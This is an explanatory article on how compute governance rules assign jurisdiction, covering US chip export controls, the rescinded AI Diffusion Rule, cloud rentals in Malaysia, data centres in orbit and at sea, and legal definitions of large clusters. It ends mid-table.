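# The jurisdictional scope of compute governance: national territory, data-centre clusters and remote access

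## Compute, cloud services and the legal bases of jurisdiction

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centres that AI systems run on. "Compute" means computing power. Governments already control which countries and companies may buy advanced chips. Some have also asked cloud companies about their customers or placed duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computation to produce.

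The jurisdictional scope of a compute governance rule is the set of machines, companies and activities to which it applies. Lawmakers can define that scope by national territory, by data centre, by the computation that produces a single model, or by the customer who uses chips remotely from abroad. The choice is difficult because AI projects often span several countries. A company can train a model in a country where it has no office, through an operator from another country, on hardware designed in California.

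### Why governments regulate the hardware

Developers build AI models from data, software and computing power. Data and software can be copied at almost no cost and cross borders without passing through customs. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, install, power and cool, and that inspectors can count.

AI chips also come from few companies. The research group Epoch AI compiles a database, *AI Chip Sales*, from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips together provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Counting the chips is still harder in practice than in principle, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. The top of a typical Epoch AI estimate range is about twice the bottom.

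*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, and notes that the upfront expense leads many developers to rent computing power. It focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a rule aimed at that scale would leave nearly everyone else unaffected. It also points out that cloud providers keep their own records of who used computing power and how much, so a regulator with access to those records would not have to rely wholly on AI developers' reports about themselves.

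The United States figures so heavily in this subject because most of the hardware is there. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining roughly 18% is in third countries, where the law of the host state is most likely to overlap with that of a foreign supplier's, operator's or customer's home state. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a rule with a fixed capacity threshold covers more machines every year unless someone revises it.

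### From the chip to the cloud service

The smallest unit that regulators deal with is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Manufacturers mount several chips, commonly eight, in a server and stack servers in racks. One of Nvidia's rack systems holds 72 of its B200 chips. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A data centre is the facility that houses this equipment and provides its power, cooling and security. It may hold several clusters, and a fast enough network can join chips in separate buildings into a single cluster.

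Cloud services sit on top. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Cloud Computing and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguish the standard types by how much the provider manages:

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents out basic resources such as virtual machines and storage. The customer decides what runs on them, and the provider maintains the hardware.
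- Platform as a service (PaaS) adds a managed environment in which the customer builds, tests and deploys its own applications.
- Software as a service (SaaS) delivers a finished application over the internet. A chatbot is an example.

A chatbot user and a company training a model on rented chips both use remote hardware, but only the company decides what the hardware computes. Heim and colleagues use this distinction to set the scope of their proposals, which cover IaaS and those PaaS offerings that leave the customer enough freedom, but exclude services that give access to a ready-made model.

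Two technical features of the cloud create legal difficulties. Virtualisation lets one physical machine behave like several, so a provider can serve many customers from the same hardware while keeping their data apart. Self-service ordering lets customers start or stop using machines without contacting the provider's staff. A chip can therefore stay in one rack for years while its users and their nationalities change from hour to hour, with no shipping document to record the change.

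### The parties to a rental

Suppose a company headquartered in China rents 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Malaysian data centre operated by a Singaporean company. The Chinese company's engineers log in from China over the internet and train their own model, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

That arrangement involves several businesses. The chip maker is Nvidia, which designs and sells the chips but has foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, fabricate them. The exporter sends the hardware across a border, and may be Nvidia, a server manufacturer or a distributor. The chip owner holds title to the machines. The operator runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it, and the customer rents the computing power. A reseller may buy capacity in bulk from the operator and rent it to customers, in which case the operator may not know who the final user is. The customer may also belong to a parent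 company in another country.

A single firm can fill all these roles, or several firms can divide them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wrote a rule on AI chips that has since been rescinded. The rule allowed for arrangements in which different companies own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the computer systems and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A large AI company may instead own its data centres and be its own customer. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to apply there as well, so that no developer escapes them by labelling its usage internal.

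For jurisdiction, the company usually matters more than the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, counts a firm as an operator if it runs the facility or provides cloud services from it, but not if it supplies only money or hardware. In the Malaysian example, the operator also owns the chips and deals directly with the customer, so the only parties are the supplier, the operator and the customer.

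### Measuring capacity and work

Capacity is the number of arithmetic operations a chip or cluster can perform each second, while work is the total number a job took, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). Writers often use "FLOP" for both, which causes confusion when a law sets a threshold.

US export rules measure capacity in total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

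TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives similar scores for both. For example, the October 2023 rule controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip's number formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

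*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100 chip at a TPP of 15,832 and the B200 at about 36,000. For a group of chips, BIS adds the scores to get an aggregate TPP. The 2,000 B200s in Malaysia therefore have an aggregate TPP of about 72 million.

Analysts outside government prefer to measure computing power in H100-equivalents, because readers can picture the unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip in wide use in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts a chip to this unit by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. By this measure, one B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, and the Malaysian rental equals about 4,550.

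TPP and H100-equivalents both come from specification sheets. Real performance also depends on other factors, such as how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, so it can differ widely from these measures. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. BIS seems to have recognised this problem too. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for the chips that BIS became more willing to license for China in January 2026.

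Neither unit accounts for time. At their theoretical peak, 2,000 B200s perform about 9 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 2.3 × 10^25 in thirty days, though real jobs achieve less. Twice as many chips would produce the same total in half the time. A capacity threshold can therefore cover a large cluster that sits idle, while a threshold on total work can miss the same cluster if each customer rents it only briefly.

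### The bases of jurisdiction

International law allows a state to regulate conduct only if the state has a recognised connection to it. Richardson and colleagues take their account of these connections from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American digest of foreign relations law. Four of the connections are relevant to compute.

The territorial principle, that a state may regulate what happens on its own soil, is the least controversial basis of jurisdiction. Malaysia may therefore set conditions for a data centre in Malaysia, whoever owns it. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli point out that data in a foreign data centre also fall under the host country's jurisdiction, which worries defence and intelligence agencies that store information abroad.

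The effects principle, which many lawyers treat as a branch of the territorial principle, allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. Its application to compute is uncertain, because renting chips does not by itself affect a distant country. Someone may later use the resulting model for a cyberattack that does, but the attack may come long after the rental and from a different party, so a state that invokes the principle against the rental is relying on a risk of future effects.

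Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Singapore can give orders to the Singaporean operator about its Malaysian business, and China can do the same to the Chinese customer. Richardson and colleagues call operators jurisdictional "hooks" because a government without territorial jurisdiction over a data centre may still have jurisdiction over the company that runs it.

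The protective principle covers a narrow class of conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens a state's security or basic functions. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency, and the harm need not have occurred yet. According to Richardson and colleagues, the United States and China have relied on nationality and the protective principle for laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Applying the principle to an ordinary commercial rental of computing power would stretch it further, and the case for doing so depends on how dangerous one thinks that computing power is.

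Many American chip rules single out companies headquartered in China. Under the nationality principle, a company's Chinese nationality gives China, not the United States, a claim over it. When US law restricts a sale because the buyer's parent is in Beijing, the buyer's nationality determines whether the rule applies, but the authority for the rule has to come from another basis of jurisdiction.

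Lawyers separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it, which is much more closely tied to territory. American officials may not enter a Malaysian data centre and switch off a rack without Malaysia's consent, however good the legal argument for their rule. Malaysia can send inspectors, seize equipment or cut the electricity. It also appears to want a better count of what it hosts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

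States without access to the site can put pressure on the company through things within their reach, such as its domestic assets, its executives, or its need for more chips. Richardson and colleagues add that the outcome depends on whether the company cooperates and what agreements exist between the governments.

### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

The United States makes its claim over chips abroad mainly through the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. An item "subject to" these regulations is one that they govern. That does not always mean that a seller needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Congress has authorised controls on three kinds of event, and the definitions are short:

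- An export is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016).
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016).
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016).

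Sending a B200 from California to Malaysia is an export. Sending one from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport if the chip is subject to the regulations. If the Singaporean operator later sells its chips to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer.

The rental fits none of these definitions well. The Chinese customer receives the results of a computation, but the chip does not move. Even if the customer counts as a new end user, the definition of a transfer requires a change "within the same foreign country", and this customer is in China. US law does sometimes recognise an export when nothing crosses a border. If a company in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen there, the law deems it an export to that person's country, but this concept does not cover the use of a machine. BIS used to advise that providers of computing capacity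 fall outside the regulations because they ship nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this position with the US rule of November 2026 on remote access.

The foreign direct product rule makes certain foreign-made goods subject to US regulations because of the technology used to produce them, so it can cover chips that never enter the United States. The version for advanced chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two parts, and it covers only chips that satisfy both.

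To meet the product test, a chip must be on the US list of advanced computing items. It must also either be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to US regulations, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of specified US technology or software, even if that equipment is foreign-made. Because leading chip factories depend on American design software and tools, the test is almost as certain to cover chips made in Taiwan as chips made in Arizona.

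In the text that BIS published in November 2024, the destination test requires the seller to have "knowledge" that the chip is bound either for one of a set of listed countries or for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or Country Group D:5. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company from one of these places triggers the test if it is a purchaser, a consignee (a party that receives the goods) or an end user.

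If the Chinese company in the example had tried to buy the 2,000 B200s and install them in Malaysia, it would have met the destination test as purchaser, even though Malaysia was not then on the country list. BIS would probably have refused a licence. Its January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review when a US exporter ships Nvidia's weaker H200 chip to China, but BIS keeps a presumption of denial when the same chip goes to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere. The B200 exceeds the ceiling for case-by-case review in any case. Renting looked more promising because a renter is neither a purchaser nor a consignee, and it was unclear from the text whether a renter is an end user.

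### Who could claim jurisdiction over the Malaysian rental

| State | Connection to the rental | Legal basis | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The building, the chips and the electricity are on its soil | Territorial | Inspection, seizure, import conditions, cutting off power |
| Singapore | The operator is a Singaporean company | Nationality | Fines and orders against the company and its directors |
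| China | The customer is a Chinese company whose staff work in China | Nationality and territorial | Orders to the customer and its staff |
| United States | Nvidia is American, and the chips embody US technology | Nationality over Nvidia; effects or protective over the foreign parties | Penalties for Nvidia, refusal of licences, loss of future chip supplies |
| Taiwan | The foundry made the chips there | Territorial, over the original shipment | Export licensing before the chips leave |

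The American row is the contentious one. None of the four principles gives a state authority over an object merely because the state's technology helped to make it. The United States can answer that it set conditions on technology leaving its territory and that the foreign manufacturer accepted them. That argument is strongest for the first sale of the chips. It is weaker for what a Singaporean company does with them in Malaysia two years later, when the United States has to rely on effects or the protection of its own security. Its practical leverage does not weaken as much, because the company will probably want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

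Small changes to the facts would change which country has a claim over which company. If the operator were American, the United States would gain a straightforward nationality claim over it. If the Chinese company rented through a subsidiary it had set up in Singapore, Singapore would have a nationality claim over both operator and customer, and China would have to act through the parent. The American headquarters test would give the same result as before, because it applies to the ultimate parent rather than the subsidiary.

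## National territory as the boundary

A territorial compute rule applies to machines because of the country they are in. It comes in two forms. A host state can regulate the data centres within its borders, for instance by making operators register or report how many chips they import. An exporting state can license chips by destination, so a seller needs permission to ship to one country but not another.

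### The argument from territory

The usual case for this boundary runs as follows:

1. AI computation runs on physical machines, and every machine is in some country.
2. The government of that country can inspect the machines and cut off their power.
3. A government with those powers can set conditions on what the machines compute.
4. So the host state can govern the AI that anyone trains or runs there.

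*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as well as large ones. A state that hosts data centres could, for example, demand an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts. That power would matter most to states with no leading AI developers of their own and no market big enough to make foreign developers comply.

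The first premise holds for practically every AI chip now in use, but a government may have no chips to govern. Lehdonvirta and colleagues set out to count the governments that do. In October 2023 they took a census of the cloud regions run by six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. A cloud region is a group of interconnected data centres near one city, which a customer selects when renting machines. For each region they recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips, and they interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

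The census found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22. Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip available:

- The "Compute North" consists of the United States, China and 15 others where customers could rent the A100 or H100, chips suited to training large models. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands had the H100.
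- The "Compute South" consists of 13 countries that had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, including all of the world's poorer countries.

The number of cloud regions in a country is a poor measure of its compute, since a region with a few hundred A100s counts the same as one with many thousands. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region confidential. The census also excluded Google's own AI chips and all private and government clusters. Finland is therefore classed as part of the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD processors.

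The same researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 with three European providers added. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. The United States therefore had a fifth of the regions, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 72% of the computing power. The OECD, which helped to develop the method, now collects the data automatically, but its *AI compute* page still shows only which chips are available, not how many.

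For most governments, then, the argument from territory is sound but useless, because they have little or nothing to inspect.

### What a host can see and control

Malaysia has data centres to inspect. In the 2023 census, it had one region with V100s. By November 2026, it had 55 data centres in operation and 117 approved projects, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Yet on 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026).

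Malaysia's own law is largely why its government knows little about which AI chips enter the country and who uses its data centres. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its data centres need not disclose their users, according to *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026) in The Straits Times. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips, so its permit records cover chips leaving the country but not those entering it. Norway, by contrast, requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note.

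Malaysia's planned disclosure law would narrow the gap, though it would cover only chips under US export controls. Some operators also rent out only space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines, and an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) doubted that such companies can see who ultimately uses the computing power. Electricity use is no substitute for disclosure, since the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), judged it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips in a building from its power use.

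Premise 2 is true as a statement of legal power, and a state that wants the information can pass a law to get it. Premise 3 is weaker, because cutting off the electricity stops every customer in the building, including those who have done nothing wrong. To allow one computation and forbid another, a government needs to know what each customer is running, which it can't learn by visiting the server hall.

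The host government must also be willing to use its powers. The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026) that data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A government with over a third of its approved investment in one industry has a reason to regulate it lightly.

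### The AI Diffusion Rule

An exporting state has fewer companies to watch and can refuse a sale before the chips leave. The fullest attempt to use that advantage was the AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Earlier US controls required licences only for some destinations, and BIS noted reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. In response, the rule required licences for exports worldwide, with exceptions.

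The exceptions divided countries into three groups, which the industry came to call tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered and located there could generally buy without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, for which BIS kept its existing restrictions. Every other country was in tier 2, where buyers could obtain a limited supply in several ways. The last column below gives the limits in H100 equivalents, based on TPP.

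| Route into a tier 2 country | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, with no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| "National validated end user", a vetted company with agreed security measures | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
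| "Universal validated end user", a vetted company with its headquarters in tier 1 | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country outside tier 1, and 25% in all of them together | Varies by company |

BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave adequate security assurances. It set the limits for national validated end users to keep their clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. BIS wanted the largest clusters in low-risk countries, but it was content for people elsewhere to use the resulting models over the internet and placed no new restrictions on such access.

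The rule was not purely territorial, evidently because BIS considered location alone an insufficient control. BIS applied a headquarters test here too, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany was not treated as a German company. Chip owners who used the tier 1 exception also had to promise not to rent companies from outside tier 1 enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models.

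Industry disliked nearly all of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, objected that India and Luxembourg would get the same allocation. It warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap, and that buyers would rush to file for more chips than they needed before a rival did. It also considered the low-volume allowance out of date, because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. The association's members stood to lose sales, and BIS could have answered some of these complaints by adjusting the numbers. The comparison of India with Luxembourg is harder to dismiss, because a cap per country treats each state as one unit, although neither demand for computing power nor the risk of diversion divides neatly by country.

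Allies objected to being placed in tier 2, which included seventeen EU members, among them Poland, Austria and Greece. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips debate with the Commission* (2025) records the complaint that splitting the EU between tiers divided the single market. Goods normally move from Germany to Poland without a customs check, but under the rule a shipment of AI chips across that border would have been a reexport to a capped country. European Commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued in their *Joint Statement* of January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Polish research institute PISM, in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, expected the limits to discourage leading companies from building data centres in Poland.

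The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). The text remained law until it was formally rescinded. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime, and left older controls on China and most of the Middle East in place. BIS confirms that the formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 as part of the new rule on remote access. Nobody had to obey the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have worked.

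Licensing by destination continued after the rescission. The November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments to five named countries, including Malaysia, but exempts qualifying American companies.

### Users and machines in different countries

Territorial rules work best when the user, the machine and the regulator are in the same country, but often they are not. The Kenyan start-ups Qhala and Amini work at night to rent foreign computing power more cheaply, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Kenya has jurisdiction over the companies and their staff, but a Kenyan rule about domestic data centres would not apply to the computing power they rent abroad.

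The reverse happens in Malaysia, where industry estimates suggest that about half of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia can regulate that business, but a destination-based export rule does not take the customers in China into account, because it applies to where the chips are shipped, which is Malaysia.

Strict rules can also push data-centre construction abroad. Singapore stopped allowing new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their energy use, which helped the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor to reach 22 operating data centres by January 2025, according to InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025). Johor also had cheap land and labour, so the moratorium was not the only cause, and it was not a rule about AI. But it shows that builders will cross a border when one country stops allowing new data centres.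 Analysts quoted by The Business Times expect American cloud companies that face restrictions on building at home to respond similarly, with Malaysia again among the countries that benefit.

Companies have many different regimes to choose from. Cullen International's *Global trends in data centres and cloud service providers* (2026) compares 14 jurisdictions and finds diverse policies on matters such as licensing, ownership and security. But a company that wants to build elsewhere needs land, a grid connection and chips, and may wait years for them.

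A customer can leave much faster by renting in another cloud region. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send training jobs to the United States without a significant loss of performance, while services such as voice assistants need machines close to their users. A host country therefore has more control over AI that serves its own population than over the training of new models. If it bans a certain kind of training, it may lose the customer and learn nothing more about the model.

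Worldwide export licensing was partly a response to this problem, because it leaves no unregulated country to which a seller can freely ship large numbers of chips. But it does not address customers who switch between data centres that already have the chips.

### Data centres in orbit and at sea

The law mostly extends state jurisdiction to data centres in outer space or on the high seas, which seem to be exceptions to the first premise because no state owns either place. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The Registration Convention of 1975 allows only a "launching state" to register an object. This is a state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they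 decide together which one will register it.

A satellite full of chips falls under a state's legal jurisdiction, but that state cannot send an inspector to it or cut off its power, which it generates from sunlight. The state has to act through the company, its launch and radio licences, and its ground stations, so this looks much more like regulating an operator than regulating a place.

Destination licensing has trouble with chips in orbit, because the US Export Administration Regulations provide that launching an item into space is not an export. Chips launched from Florida never arrive in any country, so no national cap would count them. The regulations do treat some transfers of a spacecraft's ownership, control or registration to foreigners as exports, but a foreign customer who only rents the spacecraft's computing power acquires none of these.

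Several American companies are pursuing data centres in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying Google's own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. If these companies register their satellites in the United States, it will be both the registry state and the operator's home state. A company that chooses a launching state for its lax supervision would be harder to govern.

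At sea, jurisdiction over a data centre under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea depends on its distance from shore and whether it is a fixed installation or a ship. A coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles out. Up to 200 nautical miles, it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and installations built for economic purposes, which would include a fixed data-centre platform. A ship on the high seas falls under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The convention calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but many shipowners register in Panama or Liberia with little other connection to either, and the owner of a floating data centre could do the same. If the ship anchored for years inside the 200-mile zone, lawyers could argue about whether it was still a ship or had become an installation.

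Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, a Japanese shipping company, and Kinetics, an energy company in the Turkish Karpowership group, agreed in 2025 to convert a ship into a floating data centre. They aim to open it in 2027 and intend to moor it in port, where the port state can send inspectors aboard in the ordinary way.

### The territorial test in the Malaysian example

Malaysia could regulate the 2,000 B200s that the Chinese company rents there, but very little of its law currently applies to the rental. The operator needed no import licence, a permit is required only if the chips leave the country, and the operator need not tell the government about its customer. The planned disclosure law would reveal that 2,000 American chips had arrived, but that information alone would not show what the Chinese engineers were training.

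The Diffusion Rule would have counted the chips against Malaysia. Their aggregate TPP of 72 million is well above the annual low-volume allowance, so the operator would have needed a licence or validated status to buy them all at once. Under an ordinary licence, they would have taken up about 9% of Malaysia's allocation. The operator could have avoided the licence by spreading the purchase of 2,000 B200s over 2025, 2026 and 2027, because the allowance covered about 750 a year.

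## The single data-centre cluster as the boundary

A facility-based rule imposes duties on whoever owns or runs a cluster above a set capacity. The state still needs jurisdiction over the site or the operator, but it can concentrate on the few places where someone could train a very large model instead of tracking every chip that enters the country.

### Why regulators look at large clusters

Large clusters are hard to hide. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need roughly 130 megawatts before any cooling. Such a site needs a heavy grid connection and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy for governments to find and that clusters of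 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these judgements with a real search. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans.

A large cluster has an identifiable operator, the company that signed the electricity contract and employs the technicians. That company stays the same when its customers change.

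Few companies have clusters this large. When BIS proposed a reporting rule for large models and clusters in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, according to the Federal Register (2024). It expected the paperwork to take these companies 5,000 hours a year in total. An agency can deal with 15 companies individually, but not with every buyer of AI chips.

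A cluster's capacity limits how much anyone can compute there in a given time, though it does not show what they are computing. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, the threshold in several American texts, needs at least 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations. At 40% of its theoretical peak, it needs about a month. A government with a complete list of such clusters would therefore know every site that could do that much computation on its own in a month, though a developer might train a model across several smaller sites.

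### Legal definitions of a cluster

Training divides one job among many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave the chips idle much of the time. Lawmakers have therefore combined a capacity threshold with a minimum network speed, and some have also required the machines to be in one place.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included all of these elements. It covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be "transitively connected", so if machine A was linked to B and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report the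 cluster's location and total computing power. This definition was a default, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (notes to the US Code, CustomsMobile).

BIS had meanwhile proposed a longer-lasting version in 2024. It dropped the single-data-centre condition, raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and kept the capacity threshold at 10^20. Companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter of clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. An American company's branch in Malaysia would therefore have had to report a large cluster there. A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is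 a separate company under Malaysian law, so the proposal does not seem to cover it.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalised in November 2024. Two months later, the president revoked the executive order that had told BIS to write it. BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so a future administration could revive the proposal without new legislation.

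California's legislature passed a similar definition in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. It set the network speed at over 100 Gbit/s and the capacity at 10^20 operations per second or more, and did not require a single site. The bill went further than reporting. It would have required operators to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, ask about the customer's purpose, and be able to shut down the resources it was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of its focus on the largest models rather than its definition of a cluster.

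Scher and colleagues take a much stricter approach in their draft treaty. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips satisfy at least one of these tests:

- They are in the same physical location.
- The total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.
- A network joins them to perform workloads together.

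Each signatory state would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. It would have to register the chips' types, quantities and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft has no legal force and states that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the 16-chip threshold.

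| | Order 14110 | BIS proposal | SB 1047 | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | Any | Any | Being in one place is enough, but not necessary |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or joint workloads |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, without sparsity | At least 10^20 | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
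| Main duty | Report the cluster | Notify BIS quarterly | Check customers, be able to shut down | Move chips to monitored sites |
| Standing | Revoked in January 2025 | Proposal only | Vetoed in September 2024 | Proposal only |

Suppose an operator has 30,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, joined by a 200 Gbit/s link. Together the buildings exceed 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, but neither does alone. Under SB 1047 they would have formed one cluster. Under the BIS proposal the link was too slow, so they would have counted as two clusters, each below the threshold. Under Order 14110 the answer depends on whether two buildings on one campus are a "single datacenter", which the order did not define. The draft treaty covers each building on its own. It would also cover any building that held three eight-chip H100 servers, even if they belonged to three unrelated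 tenants.

The operator could also deliberately slow a link to stay below the network threshold. This would make joint training less efficient and reduce the gain from evasion, but the operator would lose almost nothing if customers rented the two halves separately anyway.

### What 10^20 means in chips

The number of chips behind a capacity of 10^20 depends on the length of the numbers they multiply, which Order 14110 did not specify. Dividing a chip's TPP by the bit length gives its rate in trillions of operations per second. The H100, with its TPP of 15,832, performs 15,832 ÷ 8 = 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing 10^20 by that rate gives about 50,500 chips. The same method gives these results:

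| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
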